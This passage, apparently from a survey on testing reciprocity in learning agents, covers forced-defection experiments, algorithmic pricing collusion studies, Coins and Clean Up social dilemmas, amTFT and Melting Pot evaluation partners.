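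*Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that cooperates far more with a copy of itself than with another partner. The agent plays a series of 50 matches, each 20 rounds long, and a learned rule revises its policy after each match. In self-play, both copies cooperated in 93.4 per cent of rounds overall and 99.8 per cent by the end. The agent also played a *naive learner*, which adjusts its own policy after each match as if its opponent's policy were fixed. By the end of that series, the naive learner cooperated in 92.9 per cent of rounds and the agent in 16.4 per cent.

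AllC and AllD each made up 10 per cent of this agent's opponents in the first stage of training, but Lee and colleagues did not test it against them. Because the agent defects so often against a partner that nearly always cooperates, it would probably defect against AllC too, and the AllD-minus-AllC difference would probably be small.

Lee and colleagues then gave the agent its final policy at the start of the series and kept it fixed. The naive learner now cooperated in only 14.1 per cent of rounds, so the agent had won the learner's cooperation by changing its policy from match to match. A scripted test of the final policy would show how the agent treats its partners but not how it influenced them.

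### When the same pair does not meet again

An agent in a group can also benefit from a good reputation with third parties. Lin, Poupart and colleagues (2026), in *The Reciprocity Gradient*, trained a single agent among scripted opponents and tested how well it did when direct reciprocity was no longer available.

In each interaction, a donor chooses how much to give, from 0 to 1. A full donation costs the donor 1 and gives the recipient 10. The recipient then publishes a rating of the donor, which becomes part of the donor's reputation. The learner chooses both how much to give and how to rate others. To train it, Lin and colleagues used its opponents' public behaviour to fit models of them. They then calculated how a small change in the learner's policy would alter reputations, the opponents' later donations and, through these, the learner's reward.

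In the main experiment, the learner played with two scripted opponents. One never gave anything, and the other, HybridCoop, gave more when its own reputation and the recipient's were both higher. It gave almost the full amount when both were 1, half when both were 0.5, and almost nothing when both were 0. To do well, the learner had to keep a good reputation and use its ratings to raise HybridCoop's.

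Lin and colleagues checked whether the learned policies were conditional by feeding the donation policy 21 evenly spaced values of the recipient's reputation and measuring how much its output varied. They did the same for the rating policy with 21 sizes of donation. This resembles the comparison between AllD and AllC, but with 21 levels of past conduct instead of two. A policy that gave more to recipients with worse reputations would vary just as much, so the researchers also had to look at how donations changed with reputation. The learner gave little to recipients with low reputations and a lot to those with high ones.

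They then disabled direct reciprocity by letting each donor meet each recipient only once per episode. The table shows the results of seven training runs in each condition, with payoffs given as a percentage of what full cooperation would earn.

| | Pairs can meet repeatedly | Each donor meets each recipient once |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Payoff per interaction | 2.21 (98%) | 1.81 (80%) |
| Runs with a conditional donation policy | 7 of 7 | 6 of 7 |
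| Runs with a conditional rating policy | 7 of 7 | 0 of 7 |

When each pair met only once, the learner usually still based its donations on the recipient's reputation, but it began to give everyone the same rating. Lin and colleagues explain that when pairs meet repeatedly, giving HybridCoop a good rating can lead it to donate more to the learner later in the episode. With single meetings, this benefit largely disappeared, and the training signal for the rating policy became about five times weaker.

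The effect of single meetings depended on the opponents' reputation rule. In simpler experiments where the learner trained only its donation policy, single meetings lowered its payoff from 91 to 70 per cent of the full-cooperation level when opponents used a forgiving rule, but left it at 73 per cent when they used a strict one.

Payoffs alone would not have shown whether the learner was responding to anyone. Lin and colleagues ran a standard reinforcement-learning method for comparison. When pairs could meet repeatedly, it too earned 1.81 with HybridCoop and the defector, even though its donation and rating policies barely varied. The learner limited to single meetings earned the same amount while giving more to recipients with better reputations.

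The check also does not completely rule out direct reciprocity. Each donor meets each recipient once, but any two agents meet twice, once in each role. If A gives to B first, B can publish a good rating of A and then respond to A's improved reputation when it is B's turn to give. An experimenter could prevent this by arranging the three agents in a circle, so that each gives only to the next and none can give back to its donor.

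## What does a single forced defection reveal?

An experimenter can let two agents settle into cooperation, force one of them to defect in a single round, and then make it cooperate again. The other agent's moves show whether it retaliates and whether it goes back to cooperating when its partner does. They also show when its response starts, how large it is and how long it lasts. A partner that always defects can show only whether the agent retaliates, because that partner never goes back to cooperating.

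### One defection in ten rounds

Suppose a scripted partner defects in round 4 and cooperates in the other nine rounds. All the rules below cooperate in rounds 1 to 4, so the table gives only the agent's moves in rounds 5 to 10. The last column shows what changes if the partner also defects in round 7.

| Agent's rule | Partner defects in round 4 | Partner defects in rounds 4 and 7 |
| --- | --- | --- |
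| TFT | D C C C C C | D C C D C C |
| Generous TFT (g = ½) | D half the time in round 5, otherwise C | D half the time in rounds 5 and 8, otherwise C |
| AllC | C C C C C C | C C C C C C |
| Tit-for-two-tats | C C C C C C | C C C C C C |
| Grim trigger | D D D D D D | D D D D D D |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | D D D D D D | D D D C C C |

After one forced defection, TFT defects once, in round 5, and generous TFT does so half the time. AllC and tit-for-two-tats never defect in response, and only two forced defections in a row would distinguish them. Grim and win-stay-lose-shift (WSLS) both defect in all six remaining rounds. A second forced defection in round 7 distinguishes them, because WSLS cooperates after mutual defection and grim does not.

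The same test can measure rules that involve chance. Take an agent that always cooperates after mutual cooperation, so that p_CC = 1. It defects in round 5 with probability 1 − p_CD. Each time it defects on the now cooperative partner, it returns to cooperation in the next round with probability p_DC. The probability that it is still defecting k rounds after round 5 is therefore

(1 − p_CD)(1 − p_DC)^k

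The size of the first response gives p_CD, and the rate at which the response fades gives p_DC. If p_CD is 0.2 and p_DC is 0.5, the agent defects in 80 per cent of games in round 5, 40 per cent in round 6 and 20 per cent in round 7. The remaining entry, p_DD, applies only after a round in which both players defect. Grim and WSLS are both defecting in round 7, so p_DD would apply to their next move if the partner also defected in that round.

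Each game provides only one observation of p_CD. If the true value is near ½, it takes about 100 games to estimate it to within 10 percentage points with 95 per cent confidence.

The experimenter also needs games with no forced defection, because an agent might defect in round 5 anyway. Another useful check is to move the forced defection. If the partner defects in round 6 instead of round 4, a TFT agent should defect in round 7 instead of round 5.

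### When the partner can respond too

Suppose the focal agent plays a live partner, such as a copy of itself. If the experimenter forces the partner to defect in round 4 but lets it follow its own rule from round 5 on, the partner may not return to cooperation.

| Rule of both agents | Focal agent, rounds 4 to 10 | Partner, rounds 4 to 10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TFT | C D C D C D C | D C D C D C D |
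| Win-stay-lose-shift | C D C C C C C | D D C C C C C |
| Grim trigger | C D D D D D D | D D D D D D D |

Two TFT agents take turns retaliating, just as they do after an accidental defection. The focal agent defects in rounds 5, 7 and 9, though it would have defected only once against the scripted partner.

WSLS changes in the opposite direction, from six defections to one. An experimenter who expected TFT to retaliate once and then resume cooperating would see that pattern from two WSLS agents but not from two TFT agents.

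When the partner is live, only the focal agent's first response is easy to interpret. In round 5, the forced defection is the only change the focal agent has seen. From round 6 on, the focal agent's moves also depend on how the partner reacted to having been forced to defect and to the focal agent's moves. A scripted partner avoids this problem, but then the experimenter cannot see whether the pair would have returned to cooperation on its own.

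### Forcing a seller to cut its price

The most developed use of this design comes from economics. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) tested whether pricing programs can learn to collude. Economists call high prices collusion only when each seller keeps its price high because the other would punish a cut.

In the simulation, two sellers each choose one of 15 prices, from 1.43 to 1.97, in every period. Sellers competing in a single period would charge about 1.47, and sellers maximising their joint profit would charge about 1.93. Each seller uses *Q-learning*, a method that keeps a table of the estimated long-run value of every action in every situation and updates one entry after each action. Here a situation is the pair of prices from the previous period, so there are 15 × 15 = 225 situations.

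The algorithms start by choosing prices at random and gradually shift to the prices with the highest estimated values. Calvano and colleagues treated training as complete once neither seller's preferred price in any situation had changed for 100,000 periods. Across 1,000 independent sessions, average profits ended up about 85 per cent of the way from the competitive level to the joint maximum.

Calvano and colleagues then forced one seller to cut its price for one period, to whatever would earn it the most in that period. Afterwards, the seller went back to its learned policy. The rival cut its own price in response, and in most cases the price war ended after five to seven periods. In more than 95 per cent of cases, the forced seller earned less overall than it would have without the cut.

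They repeated the test for every possible price cut. Among pairs that had settled at 1.78, the rival cut its price by about 13 per cent, to roughly 1.54, whether the forced seller had dropped to 1.74 or to 1.43. A seller that copied its rival's last price, which is the closest equivalent to TFT, would have charged 1.74 or 1.43. The trained sellers therefore punished small cuts more harshly than TFT would, and large cuts more mildly.

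The return to high prices also counts against TFT. Both sellers were responding to each other, and two TFT agents would have kept taking turns defecting. Two WSLS agents would have returned to high prices, and according to *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (2025), the most successful algorithms in a simplified market learned WSLS.

Calvano and colleagues concluded more broadly that the sellers had learned a *reward-punishment scheme*. Their second kind of evidence was that prices were much more competitive when the sellers put little weight on the future, so that later punishment could not outweigh an immediate gain. The profit gain fell from over 80 per cent to 16 per cent when the researchers lowered the discount factor from 0.95 to 0.35. Sellers with no memory of past prices also made only modest extra profits.

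### What happens after a price rise

If the rival's response is a punishment for undercutting, it should not follow a price rise. Epivent and Lambin (2024), in *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes*, found that price rises also set off price wars. They also found that algorithms sometimes settled on an outcome worse for both sellers than ordinary competition, and then punished deviations from that outcome too.

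Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, measured both responses in 1,024 newly trained pairs with frozen policies. After a forced cut, the rival lowered its price in 1,013 pairs, by an average of 0.30 from about 1.78. After a forced rise to the joint-profit price, the rival lowered its price in 960 pairs, by about 0.27.

The two forced moves have opposite effects on the rival's profit. With the demand formula used in these experiments, a rival charging 1.775 loses about 30 per cent of its profit for that period when the other seller makes its most profitable cut. It gains about 23 per cent when the other seller raises its price to 1.925, because customers switch to the cheaper product. Yet the rival's responses to the two moves were nearly the same size.

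This is strong evidence against TFT, since a seller that copies its partner would raise its price after a rise. It is weaker evidence against punishment in general. In the grim-trigger scheme that *Learning to Charge More* (2025) analyses, sellers keep charging an agreed price only if everyone charged exactly that price in the previous period, so a price above it would trigger punishment just as a price below it would. Epivent and Lambin, as well as Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, also accept that retaliating against a rise can be part of an equilibrium. But a seller following such a rule responds to any departure from the usual price, whether or not it was harmed.

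### A return to cooperation without mutual punishment

den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, showed that the whole sequence of a cut, a price war and a recovery can occur when only one of the sellers ever retaliates. They used two prices, high (C) and low (D). Seller A follows the rule (1, 1, 0, 1), with the entries in the usual order p_CC, p_CD, p_DC, p_DD, and seller B follows (1, 0, 1, 1). The table shows what happens when an experimenter forces each of them in turn to defect in period 1.

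| | Period 0 | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, when A is forced | C | D | D | C |
| B, when A is forced | C | C | D | C |
| A, when B is forced | C | C | C | C |
| B, when B is forced | C | D | C | C |

When the experimenter forces A to defect, B retaliates once and both sellers then return to the high price. With the profits in this market, the defection costs A more than it gains if A's discount factor is above about 0.27. Only A faces this threat of retaliation, although the test makes it look as if both sellers do. A never retaliates when B defects, so B could charge the low price in every period and lose nothing, but it keeps its price high.

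The example shows that forcing one agent to defect reveals only the other agent's rule. B reciprocates. Its rule differs from TFT only in p_DD, and its reciprocity contrast is ½. A's contrast is −½, so A is more likely to cooperate after its partner defects than after its partner cooperates. An experimenter who forced only A to defect would not learn this about A.

Prices can also fall and recover without retaliation from the rival. In *Algorithmic Collusion Detection* (Courthoud, 2021), algorithms learned to keep prices high through self-punishment, in which a seller that has deviated punishes itself. These schemes did not depend on the rival's actions at all. An experimenter should therefore record the two agents' prices separately, because a fall in the average might come entirely from the agent that deviated.

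The recovery may not show that the sellers have learned to forgive. Once the policies are frozen, the last two prices determine the next two. There are only 225 possible pairs of prices, so the sequence must eventually repeat. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso traced it from every starting point. In 914 of their 1,024 pairs of sellers, all 225 starting points led to the same final prices or the same repeating cycle. These sellers would return to normal after any disturbance.

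For comparison, they ran the same test on sellers with random tables. Even without training, these sellers returned to their earlier prices in 70 per cent of trials, taking about 14 periods on average. Trained pairs returned in 99 per cent of trials and took about 5 periods.

Calvano and colleagues had found almost the same thing but interpreted it differently. In 92 per cent of their sessions, prices returned to their long-run level from every starting point. They took this as a sign that the algorithms could restart cooperation even after both sellers had deviated. They also argued that prices were not just drifting mechanically back to that level, because after a small cut both sellers cut their prices still further before prices recovered.

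That argument assumes that a small disturbance has a small effect, which need not be true of a Q-learning table. The entries for two neighbouring prices can be completely different, so a small price cut can keep prices away from their usual levels for a long time. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso describe the learned policies as "salt-and-pepper" away from the usual prices.

Den Boer and colleagues' evidence that every path leads back to the same prices shows that the return cannot be used as evidence for punishment. It does not rule punishment out, because two WSLS agents also return to mutual cooperation from all four possible outcomes, and den Boer and colleagues count a WSLS pair as a genuine case of reward and punishment.

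### Whether the response would stop a determined defector

A retaliation that makes one defection unprofitable may still fail to deter a longer plan. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso confirmed that a one-period price cut lost money in 92 per cent of their pairs. They then held each seller's policy fixed and calculated the most profitable sequence of prices its partner could have played against it. On average, this sequence earned the partner 17.5 per cent more than it was getting. Both sellers were already playing the best possible reply in only one pair.

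Calvano and colleagues reported that both sellers were playing best replies in about half their sessions, and that the average loss from not doing so was only 0.2 per cent. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the earlier calculation considered changes of one step at a time, whereas theirs allows a seller to keep deviating. Differences in training explain part of the gap. When they retrained five pairs with the original stopping rule, the average gain fell to 10.4 per cent, but five pairs are too few to show how much of the gain would remain in a larger sample.

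The same calculation would be useful for any agent that seems to play TFT. With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs used here, no pattern of defection beats steady cooperation against a TFT agent when the discount factor is above ½. If a longer plan does beat steady cooperation, the agent is following some other rule, even if it responds to a single defection much as TFT would.

A TFT agent should also keep its rule when it changes partners. Calvano and colleagues rematched trained sellers and let them continue learning. The profit gain fell from 85 per cent to about 20 per cent before rising again. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso rematched sellers with learning turned off, and average prices fell from 67 per cent to 13 per cent of the way between the competitive and joint-profit levels. Different habitual prices cannot be the whole explanation. They would make two sellers clash if each punished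 any departure from the price it had agreed with its old partner, but sellers from pairs that had settled on the same price did just as badly together.

In another test, each seller met a scripted grim-trigger partner that started at a cooperative price. Within four periods, 77 per cent of the sellers had undercut it and set off permanent retaliation. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude that the sellers had no working model of their opponent. But the starting price was probably unfamiliar to many of them, so some may have undercut because they had never learned what to do in that situation.

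Economists still disagree about what to call the learned behaviour. According to Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, Calvano and colleagues defended the word "genuine" in a later paper, citing the response to forced cuts and the effect of the discount factor. Lambin, in a talk, called the apparent punishment schemes "spurious" and said prices are high because the sellers learn simultaneously. In the later journal version of *Artificial Collusion*, den Boer and colleagues accept that Q-learning can reach collusive equilibria, but say it takes too long to matter to a firm.

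den Boer and colleagues had also complained that averages over many sessions could hide sessions with no punishment at all. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) addresses this with box plots of the price changes after a forced cut, and reports a reward-punishment scheme in every run it retained, though its harshness varied. A separate box plot for each period still doesn't show the path of any single run, which is a criticism den Boer and colleagues had already made of similar plots by Calvano and colleagues. Counting the runs that follow a pattern defined in advance would avoid the problem.

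### Adding a harmless deviation

The price-rise experiments suggest that tests of reciprocity should force not only a defection but also a move that is equally unusual and does the focal agent no harm. If the agent retaliates as much after the harmless move as after the defection, it is responding to the break in routine.

The ordinary prisoner's dilemma has no such move, because a cooperating partner can deviate only by defecting. The experimenter could add a third move, N, that gives both players the same payoffs as C but looks different. After several rounds of mutual cooperation, the partner would play C, N or D once and then go back to C. The table shows how the focal agent would respond in the next round.

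| Agent's rule | After C | After N | After D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AllC | C | C | C |
| TFT, treating N as cooperation | C | C | D |
| Defect after any unusual move | C | D | D |

For an agent whose choices involve chance, the useful figure is how much more often it defects after D than after N. Suppose it defects in 2 per cent of games after C, 70 per cent after N and 90 per cent after D. An experimenter who compared only C and D would attribute the whole difference of 88 percentage points to retaliation for the partner's defection. Comparing D with N shows that only 20 of those points depend on the harm.

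The agent needs to have seen N in training, or it may defect just because the move is new. N also must not help predict what the partner will do next. If partners in training often played N just before defecting, an agent that defected after N would be protecting itself against the next move, and the experimenter could mistake this for a response to anything unusual.

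## How can reciprocity be tested when helping takes many steps?

When a partner defects in round 4 of a prisoner's dilemma, the experimenter can look for a response from round 5 on, but many simulated worlds have no rounds. In Clean Up, for example, apples grow in an orchard only while a nearby river is clean enough. Picking an apple earns 1 and cleaning earns nothing, so each player would rather pick apples while the others clean. Researchers call such a game a *sequential social dilemma* because it has the incentives of a social dilemma, but cooperating or defecting takes many steps.

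Clean Up has no single "cooperate" action. A player that walks away from the river may be leaving the cleaning to others, or may have just finished a long turn at it. The harm from not cleaning also comes late, because apples keep growing until enough pollution has built up. The experimenter and the other players therefore have to infer from a stretch of a player's behaviour whether it is cooperating.

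Coins is a simpler example for two players. *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2022; first version 2017) introduced it. Coins of two colours appear on a small grid, one colour for each player. A player earns 1 for picking up any coin, but if the coin has the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. Players cooperate by taking only coins of their own colour.

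### How the time window changes the answer

One of the scripted Coins partners in *Melting Pot 2.0* retaliates if the other player takes three of its coins within any 150 steps, by taking coins of both colours for the next 150 steps. For example, if the other player takes one of its coins at each of steps 20, 80 and 140, and none after that, the scripted partner retaliates from step 140 to step 290.

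Suppose an observer who doesn't know the script divides the first 450 steps into windows. The observer marks the other player as defecting (D) in any window where it took at least one of the scripted player's coins, and marks the scripted player as D in any window it spent mostly retaliating. The last column shows how much more often the scripted player cooperated in the window after the other player cooperated than in the window after the other player defected.

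| Window | Other player | Scripted player | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 steps | D D D C C C C C C | C C C D D D C C C | 3/5 − 2/3 = −0.07 |
| 150 steps | D C C | C D C | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| 450 steps | D | C | Cannot be calculated |

The scripted player seems to ignore its partner when the windows are 50 steps long, but looks exactly like tit-for-tat (TFT) when they are 150 steps long. Even with 150-step windows, the result depends on where they start. If they start at step 75, the first two show the other player defecting and the scripted player cooperating in the next window, which looks like forgiveness.

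In a simulation, the experimenter can avoid choosing a window by saving the game, including the agent's memory, and running many copies from the same moment. The partner takes one of the agent's coins in half of the copies and leaves the coin alone in the other half. The partner then follows the same script in both halves, and the experimenter compares how often the agent takes the partner's coins at each later step. The difference between the two rates over time shows when the response starts and how long it lasts.

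The agent might respond to the missing coin rather than to the partner's act, so in a third set of copies the coin should disappear without any agent taking it. The experimenter should also start some copies after the partner has taken one or two coins, because an agent that responds only after three are taken will not respond to the first.

The agent also needs a way to add up its partner's behaviour. Zhou, Hong and Kao (2024), in *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents*, gave their agents a running balance because an agent may not be able to return help immediately. The balance rises when the partner's action increases the agent's expected reward and falls when the agent's action increases the partner's expected reward. An experimenter could calculate the same balance for any agent and check whether the agent helps more when the balance is positive.

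Even a clear response in Coins might not require memory. Zhou and colleagues cite a 2023 finding that the current state of Coins often indicates past actions. Lerer and Peysakhovich, however, argue that an agent that sees only the current screen cannot sustain cooperation, because the screen doesn't show what its partner did earlier. Replacing the agent's memory, as proposed for Supply Chain, would show whether the response depends on memory.

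### Building tit-for-tat from two policies

Lerer and Peysakhovich designed an agent, *approximate Markov tit-for-tat* (amTFT), that does something close to TFT in games of this kind. (In a Markov game, the next state depends only on the current state and the players' actions.) The agent learns two policies in self-play before it meets its partner. Both players receive the sum of their rewards while learning the cooperative policy, π_C, and only their own rewards while learning the safe policy, π_D. In Coins, an agent following π_C takes only coins of its own colour, while one following π_D takes all coins.

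The agent starts with π_C and checks each of its partner's actions against the action π_C recommends. Let Q₂(s, a) be the reward that the partner can expect if it takes action a in state s and both players then follow π_C. The partner's gain from departing from cooperation at time t, which Lerer and Peysakhovich call the *debit*, is

D_t = Q₂(s_t, a_t) − Q₂(s_t, π_C(s_t))

The agent estimates the debit by simulating the rest of the game many times. Half of the simulations start with the partner's actual action and half with the recommended one, and the debit is the difference in the partner's average reward. It is about 0 if the partner takes an equally good route to its own coin, and about 1 if the partner takes the agent's coin. The agent can therefore recognise a defection by what the partner gains, without needing a label for it.

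The agent adds up the debits, W_t = W_{t−1} + D_t. When the total passes a threshold T, it resets the total to 0 and follows π_D for k steps. It chooses k so that the punishment costs the partner more than the partner gained:

V₂(cooperate throughout) − V₂(π_D for k steps, then cooperate) > αW

Here V₂ is the partner's expected reward from then on, and α is a number greater than 1. After k steps, the agent returns to π_C. A higher threshold makes the agent less likely to punish because of an estimation error, but it also lets the partner take more without punishment. A higher α deters defection more strongly but makes mistaken punishments more harmful.

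Lerer and Peysakhovich prove that a partner does best to cooperate with an ideal version of this agent, which makes no estimation errors and punishes any gain. The proof requires the partner to lose more than d*/δ if cooperation ends for good, where d* is the most it can gain from a single departure from cooperation and δ is the discount factor. It also assumes that the partner can do no better than follow π_D during the punishment.

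In the prisoner's dilemma used so far, a partner gains 2 by defecting once and loses 2 in each round of mutual defection. If we ignore discounting, any α between 1 and 2 makes the punishment last two rounds. The agent then cooperates again even if its partner defected throughout the punishment, whereas TFT would keep defecting. Against AllD, the agent plays C D D C D D C D D C, so it defects six times in ten rounds, while TFT defects nine times. Lerer and Peysakhovich acknowledge this difference and compare the agent to win-stay-lose-shift.

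Because the response is built in, amTFT can serve as a *positive control*, a case where a working test should detect an effect. The agent also counts the remaining punishment steps, so the experimenter knows exactly when it is retaliating. If a test detects no response from amTFT, a null result from another agent means little. A test that classifies amTFT as strict TFT has missed that amTFT returns to cooperating with a partner that is still defecting.

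### Scoring the properties of tit-for-tat

Lerer and Peysakhovich wanted their agent to have four properties of TFT. It should avoid exploitation by defectors while still benefiting from cooperators, cooperate with other conditional cooperators, return to cooperation after a mistake, and be simple enough that a partner can see that cooperating pays. They tested for these properties with three scores calculated from the players' average rewards. S₁(X, Y) is the average reward of a player using strategy X against a partner using Y, and S₂(X, Y) is the partner's average reward.

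- SelfMatch(X) = S₁(X, X), how well two copies do together
- Safety(X) = S₁(X, π_D) − S₁(π_D, π_D), how much a player loses by using X instead of π_D against a defector
- IncentC(X) = S₂(X, π_C) − S₂(X, π_D), how much more a partner earns by cooperating with X than by defecting

They calculated the scores for Coins and for a version of the video game Pong in which the player who scores a point gains 1 and the other player loses 2. In this version, the players do best together by hitting the ball gently back and forth. Each pair of strategies played 1,000 games.

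| Strategy | Coins: SelfMatch | Coins: Safety | Coins: IncentC | Pong: SelfMatch | Pong: Safety | Pong: IncentC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| π_C | 68 | −58 | −41 | −1 | −18 | −14 |
| π_D | 2 | 0 | −58 | −7 | 0 | −19 |
| amTFT | 63 | −16 | 33 | −2 | −1 | 2.5 |
| Grim | 2 | 0 | −59 | −7 | 0 | −18 |

Only amTFT made its partner better off cooperating than defecting. Two copies of amTFT did almost as well together as two unconditional cooperators (π_C), and a defector could take much less from amTFT than from π_C.

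The grim strategy switches to π_D permanently as soon as its partner takes any action that π_C would not have taken. Its behavior depends on its partner's actions, but it scores almost the same as π_D because it treats harmless differences from π_C as defections. A negative IncentC therefore does not show that an agent ignores its partner.

The same is true in the ten-round prisoner's dilemma. By always cooperating instead of always defecting, a partner gives up 2 in each round, or 20 in total. A reactive agent with reciprocity r returns this with 9r extra acts of cooperation on average, each worth 4, so

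IncentC = 36r − 20

TFT scores 16 and AllC scores −20. Generous TFT with g = ½ scores −2 even though it responds to defection, so a negative score doesn't rule out reciprocity. A positive score is much stronger evidence of reciprocity, at least in Coins, because if an agent behaved the same way whatever its partner did, the partner would normally earn more by taking every coin.

Lerer and Peysakhovich also trained a new selfish agent against each of three fixed teachers in Coins. With π_C as the teacher, the agent learned to exploit it. With π_D, the agent also learned to take every coin, but slowly, because π_D usually reached the coins first. With amTFT, the agent learned to cooperate. The researchers could not repeat this test in Pong because their training method was unstable there.

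### Learning to match a partner

The amTFT agent can only switch between two policies it has already learned. In 2019, Eccles and colleagues trained agents to match their partner's degree of cooperation instead. They call these agents *imitators* and train them alongside an *innovator*, which simply maximises its own reward. An imitator receives an extra reward,

r = −(N_imitator − N_innovator)²

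where N measures how "nice" each agent has been. The extra reward is highest when the two are equally nice, so an imitator gains nothing from it by being nicer than the innovator.

In one version, the researchers wrote the measure of niceness by hand. In Coins it counts how many of the other player's coins an agent has taken, and in Cleanup (their name for Clean Up) it counts how often the agent has removed waste. In the other version, a neural network learns to predict how the innovator's actions affect the imitator's future reward. The niceness of an action is n(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), where V is the reward the imitator expects before the innovator acts and Q is the reward it expects once it knows the action. The total gives less weight to older actions:

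N = Σ γ^(t−i) n(s_i, a_i)

The factor γ makes past actions lose weight gradually instead of dropping out at a fixed cutoff. An action loses half its weight after 69 steps at γ = 0.99 and after about 7 at γ = 0.9. With a high γ, the imitator is slow to forgive, while with a low γ, a defection may lose most of its weight before the imitator has had a chance to respond.

In Coins, both kinds of imitator led to more cooperation than selfish training but less than amTFT, which achieved near-perfect cooperation. Eccles and colleagues think amTFT's abrupt switch gives the partner a clearer signal to learn from. Their own method extends more easily to larger groups. In Cleanup, the group earns the highest total reward only when some players clean while others eat. Players can divide this work in many ways, so an amTFT agent would have no single cooperative policy to compare each partner with.

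Groups of one innovator and four imitators earned far more than selfish groups in Cleanup. In a typical episode, the innovator regularly went to clean the river and several imitators then joined in. These groups also did better than selfish groups in Harvest, where apples stop growing back if the players pick a patch bare.

### Measuring one agent's influence on another

In Coins, Eccles and colleagues checked whether the imitator could recognise harm. Over 100 episodes, its network gave an average niceness of −0.35 when the innovator took the imitator's coin, and close to 0 when the innovator took its own coin or none. The imitator loses 2 points when its coin is taken. The −0.35 is smaller in size than this loss, probably because the network also gave negative values to moves towards the coin, which accounted for much of the loss in advance. These averages show that the imitator could tell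 harmful from harmless behaviour, but not that it retaliated.

They measured influence directly only in five-player Cleanup. They trained another neural network to predict every agent's next action from recorded play, including the positions of the agents, apples and waste. This network passes information between each pair of agents, and they used the size of the signal from A to B to measure A's influence on B.

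| Group | Innovator to imitator | Imitator to innovator | Imitator to imitator | Selfish agent to selfish agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Five selfish agents | | | | 0.27 |
| Hand-written niceness | 0.97 | 0.30 | 0.28 | |
| Learned niceness | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.22 | |

In both groups with imitators, the strongest influence was that of the innovator on the imitators, as the design intended. With learned niceness, however, this influence was only slightly above the figure for selfish agents, and the researchers report no margins of error for these values.

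The measure also doesn't distinguish positive from negative responses. An agent that cleaned whenever the innovator stopped would be just as predictable as one that cleaned whenever the innovator started, but only the second returns cooperation. Predicting behaviour doesn't establish its cause, either. Eccles and colleagues interpret their measure in terms of *Granger causality*, which means that one agent's past behaviour helps predict another's future behaviour. Both agents might be responding to something else, such as the state of the river. This is less likely because the network receives the positions of the waste, but a direct test would be to force the innovator to stop cleaning and count how much the imitators clean.

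In another experiment, several copies of a trained innovator continued learning together without imitators. The copies soon cleaned less and earned less. The innovator's cooperation therefore depended on the imitators, but an unconditional cleaner that kept learning would also have stopped cleaning.

### What unfamiliar partners can show

A scripted partner is harder to build when each act takes many steps, because the script has to specify how to reach a coin or clean a river. *Melting Pot 2.0* solves this with agents called *puppets*. A neural network learns separate skills, such as cleaning and eating, and a short program selects which skill to use. In Clean Up, one puppet cleans whenever at least two other players are cleaning, and another does so only when at least three are.

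The test agents never meet these partners in training, though they know the physical environment. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* does not allow them to learn during the test, so their policies are effectively frozen. The main score is their average reward, which does not show whether they adjusted to their partners.

With the Clean Up puppets, for instance, the test agents can do well by cleaning unconditionally, because the puppets do the reciprocating. Averaging over several partners doesn't solve the problem either. The next table shows the rewards that three rules earn in our ten-round prisoner's dilemma.

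| Agent's rule | With AllC | With AllD | With TFT | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AllC | 20 | −20 | 20 | 20 |
| AllD | 40 | 0 | 4 | 44 |
| TFT | 20 | −2 | 20 | 38 |

AllD has the highest total because it exploits AllC, and its lead over TFT is 6 points however long the game lasts. The scores with each partner are more useful than the total. They show that TFT does well with another TFT player and loses little to AllD, while AllC does badly with AllD, and AllD does badly with TFT.

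Partners that change during the game are even more informative. In a grid version of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, one *Melting Pot 2.0* partner defects until the other player punishes it, and then plays TFT. To do well, the test agent has to defect at first and cooperate later, which AllC, AllD and grim trigger never do. An agent with a fixed plan to defect for a while and then cooperate could still succeed, so the experimenter should vary when the partner becomes willing to cooperate.

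In the 2022 results for Coins, none of the algorithms learned to cooperate, but their scores looked misleadingly high because the scale compared them with an agent that moved at random and did extremely badly. The researchers found the problem by watching the agents play.

*Melting Pot 2.0* also proposes measuring the unfamiliar partners' reward to detect harm to others. This measurement could help test reciprocity too. Experimenters could calculate IncentC from the same games by subtracting a defecting partner's reward from a cooperating partner's reward.

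### A frozen reciprocator and a learning partner

To calculate the debit, amTFT needs to know what its partner earns. A newer method removes this requirement. Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, train an agent that estimates its partner's interests by imagining itself in the partner's place. If Q(s, a, b) is the agent's expected reward when it plays a and its partner plays b, the agent learns a cooperative policy from

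Q_C(s, a, b) = Q(s, a, b) + αQ(s, b̂, a)

where b̂ is the response it predicts from its partner and α is the weight it gives to the partner's interests. The second term swaps the two players' roles. A minus sign in place of the plus gives a defecting policy, which actively tries to lower the partner's reward.

The agent starts with the cooperative policy and keeps a running total,

G_t = max{0, G_{t−1} + δ_t}

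where δ_t is how much worse the partner's action was for the agent than the action a cooperative partner would be expected to take. When G passes a threshold, the agent resets it to 0 and defects for a fixed number of steps.

This rule responds to the agent's own loss, whereas amTFT responds to the partner's gain. Only this rule should therefore react to a partner that harms the agent without profiting from it. A partner also cannot build up credit for past kindness under this rule, because G never falls below 0. The total in amTFT has no such floor, so a partner that first gives up some of its own reward could later defect without passing the threshold.

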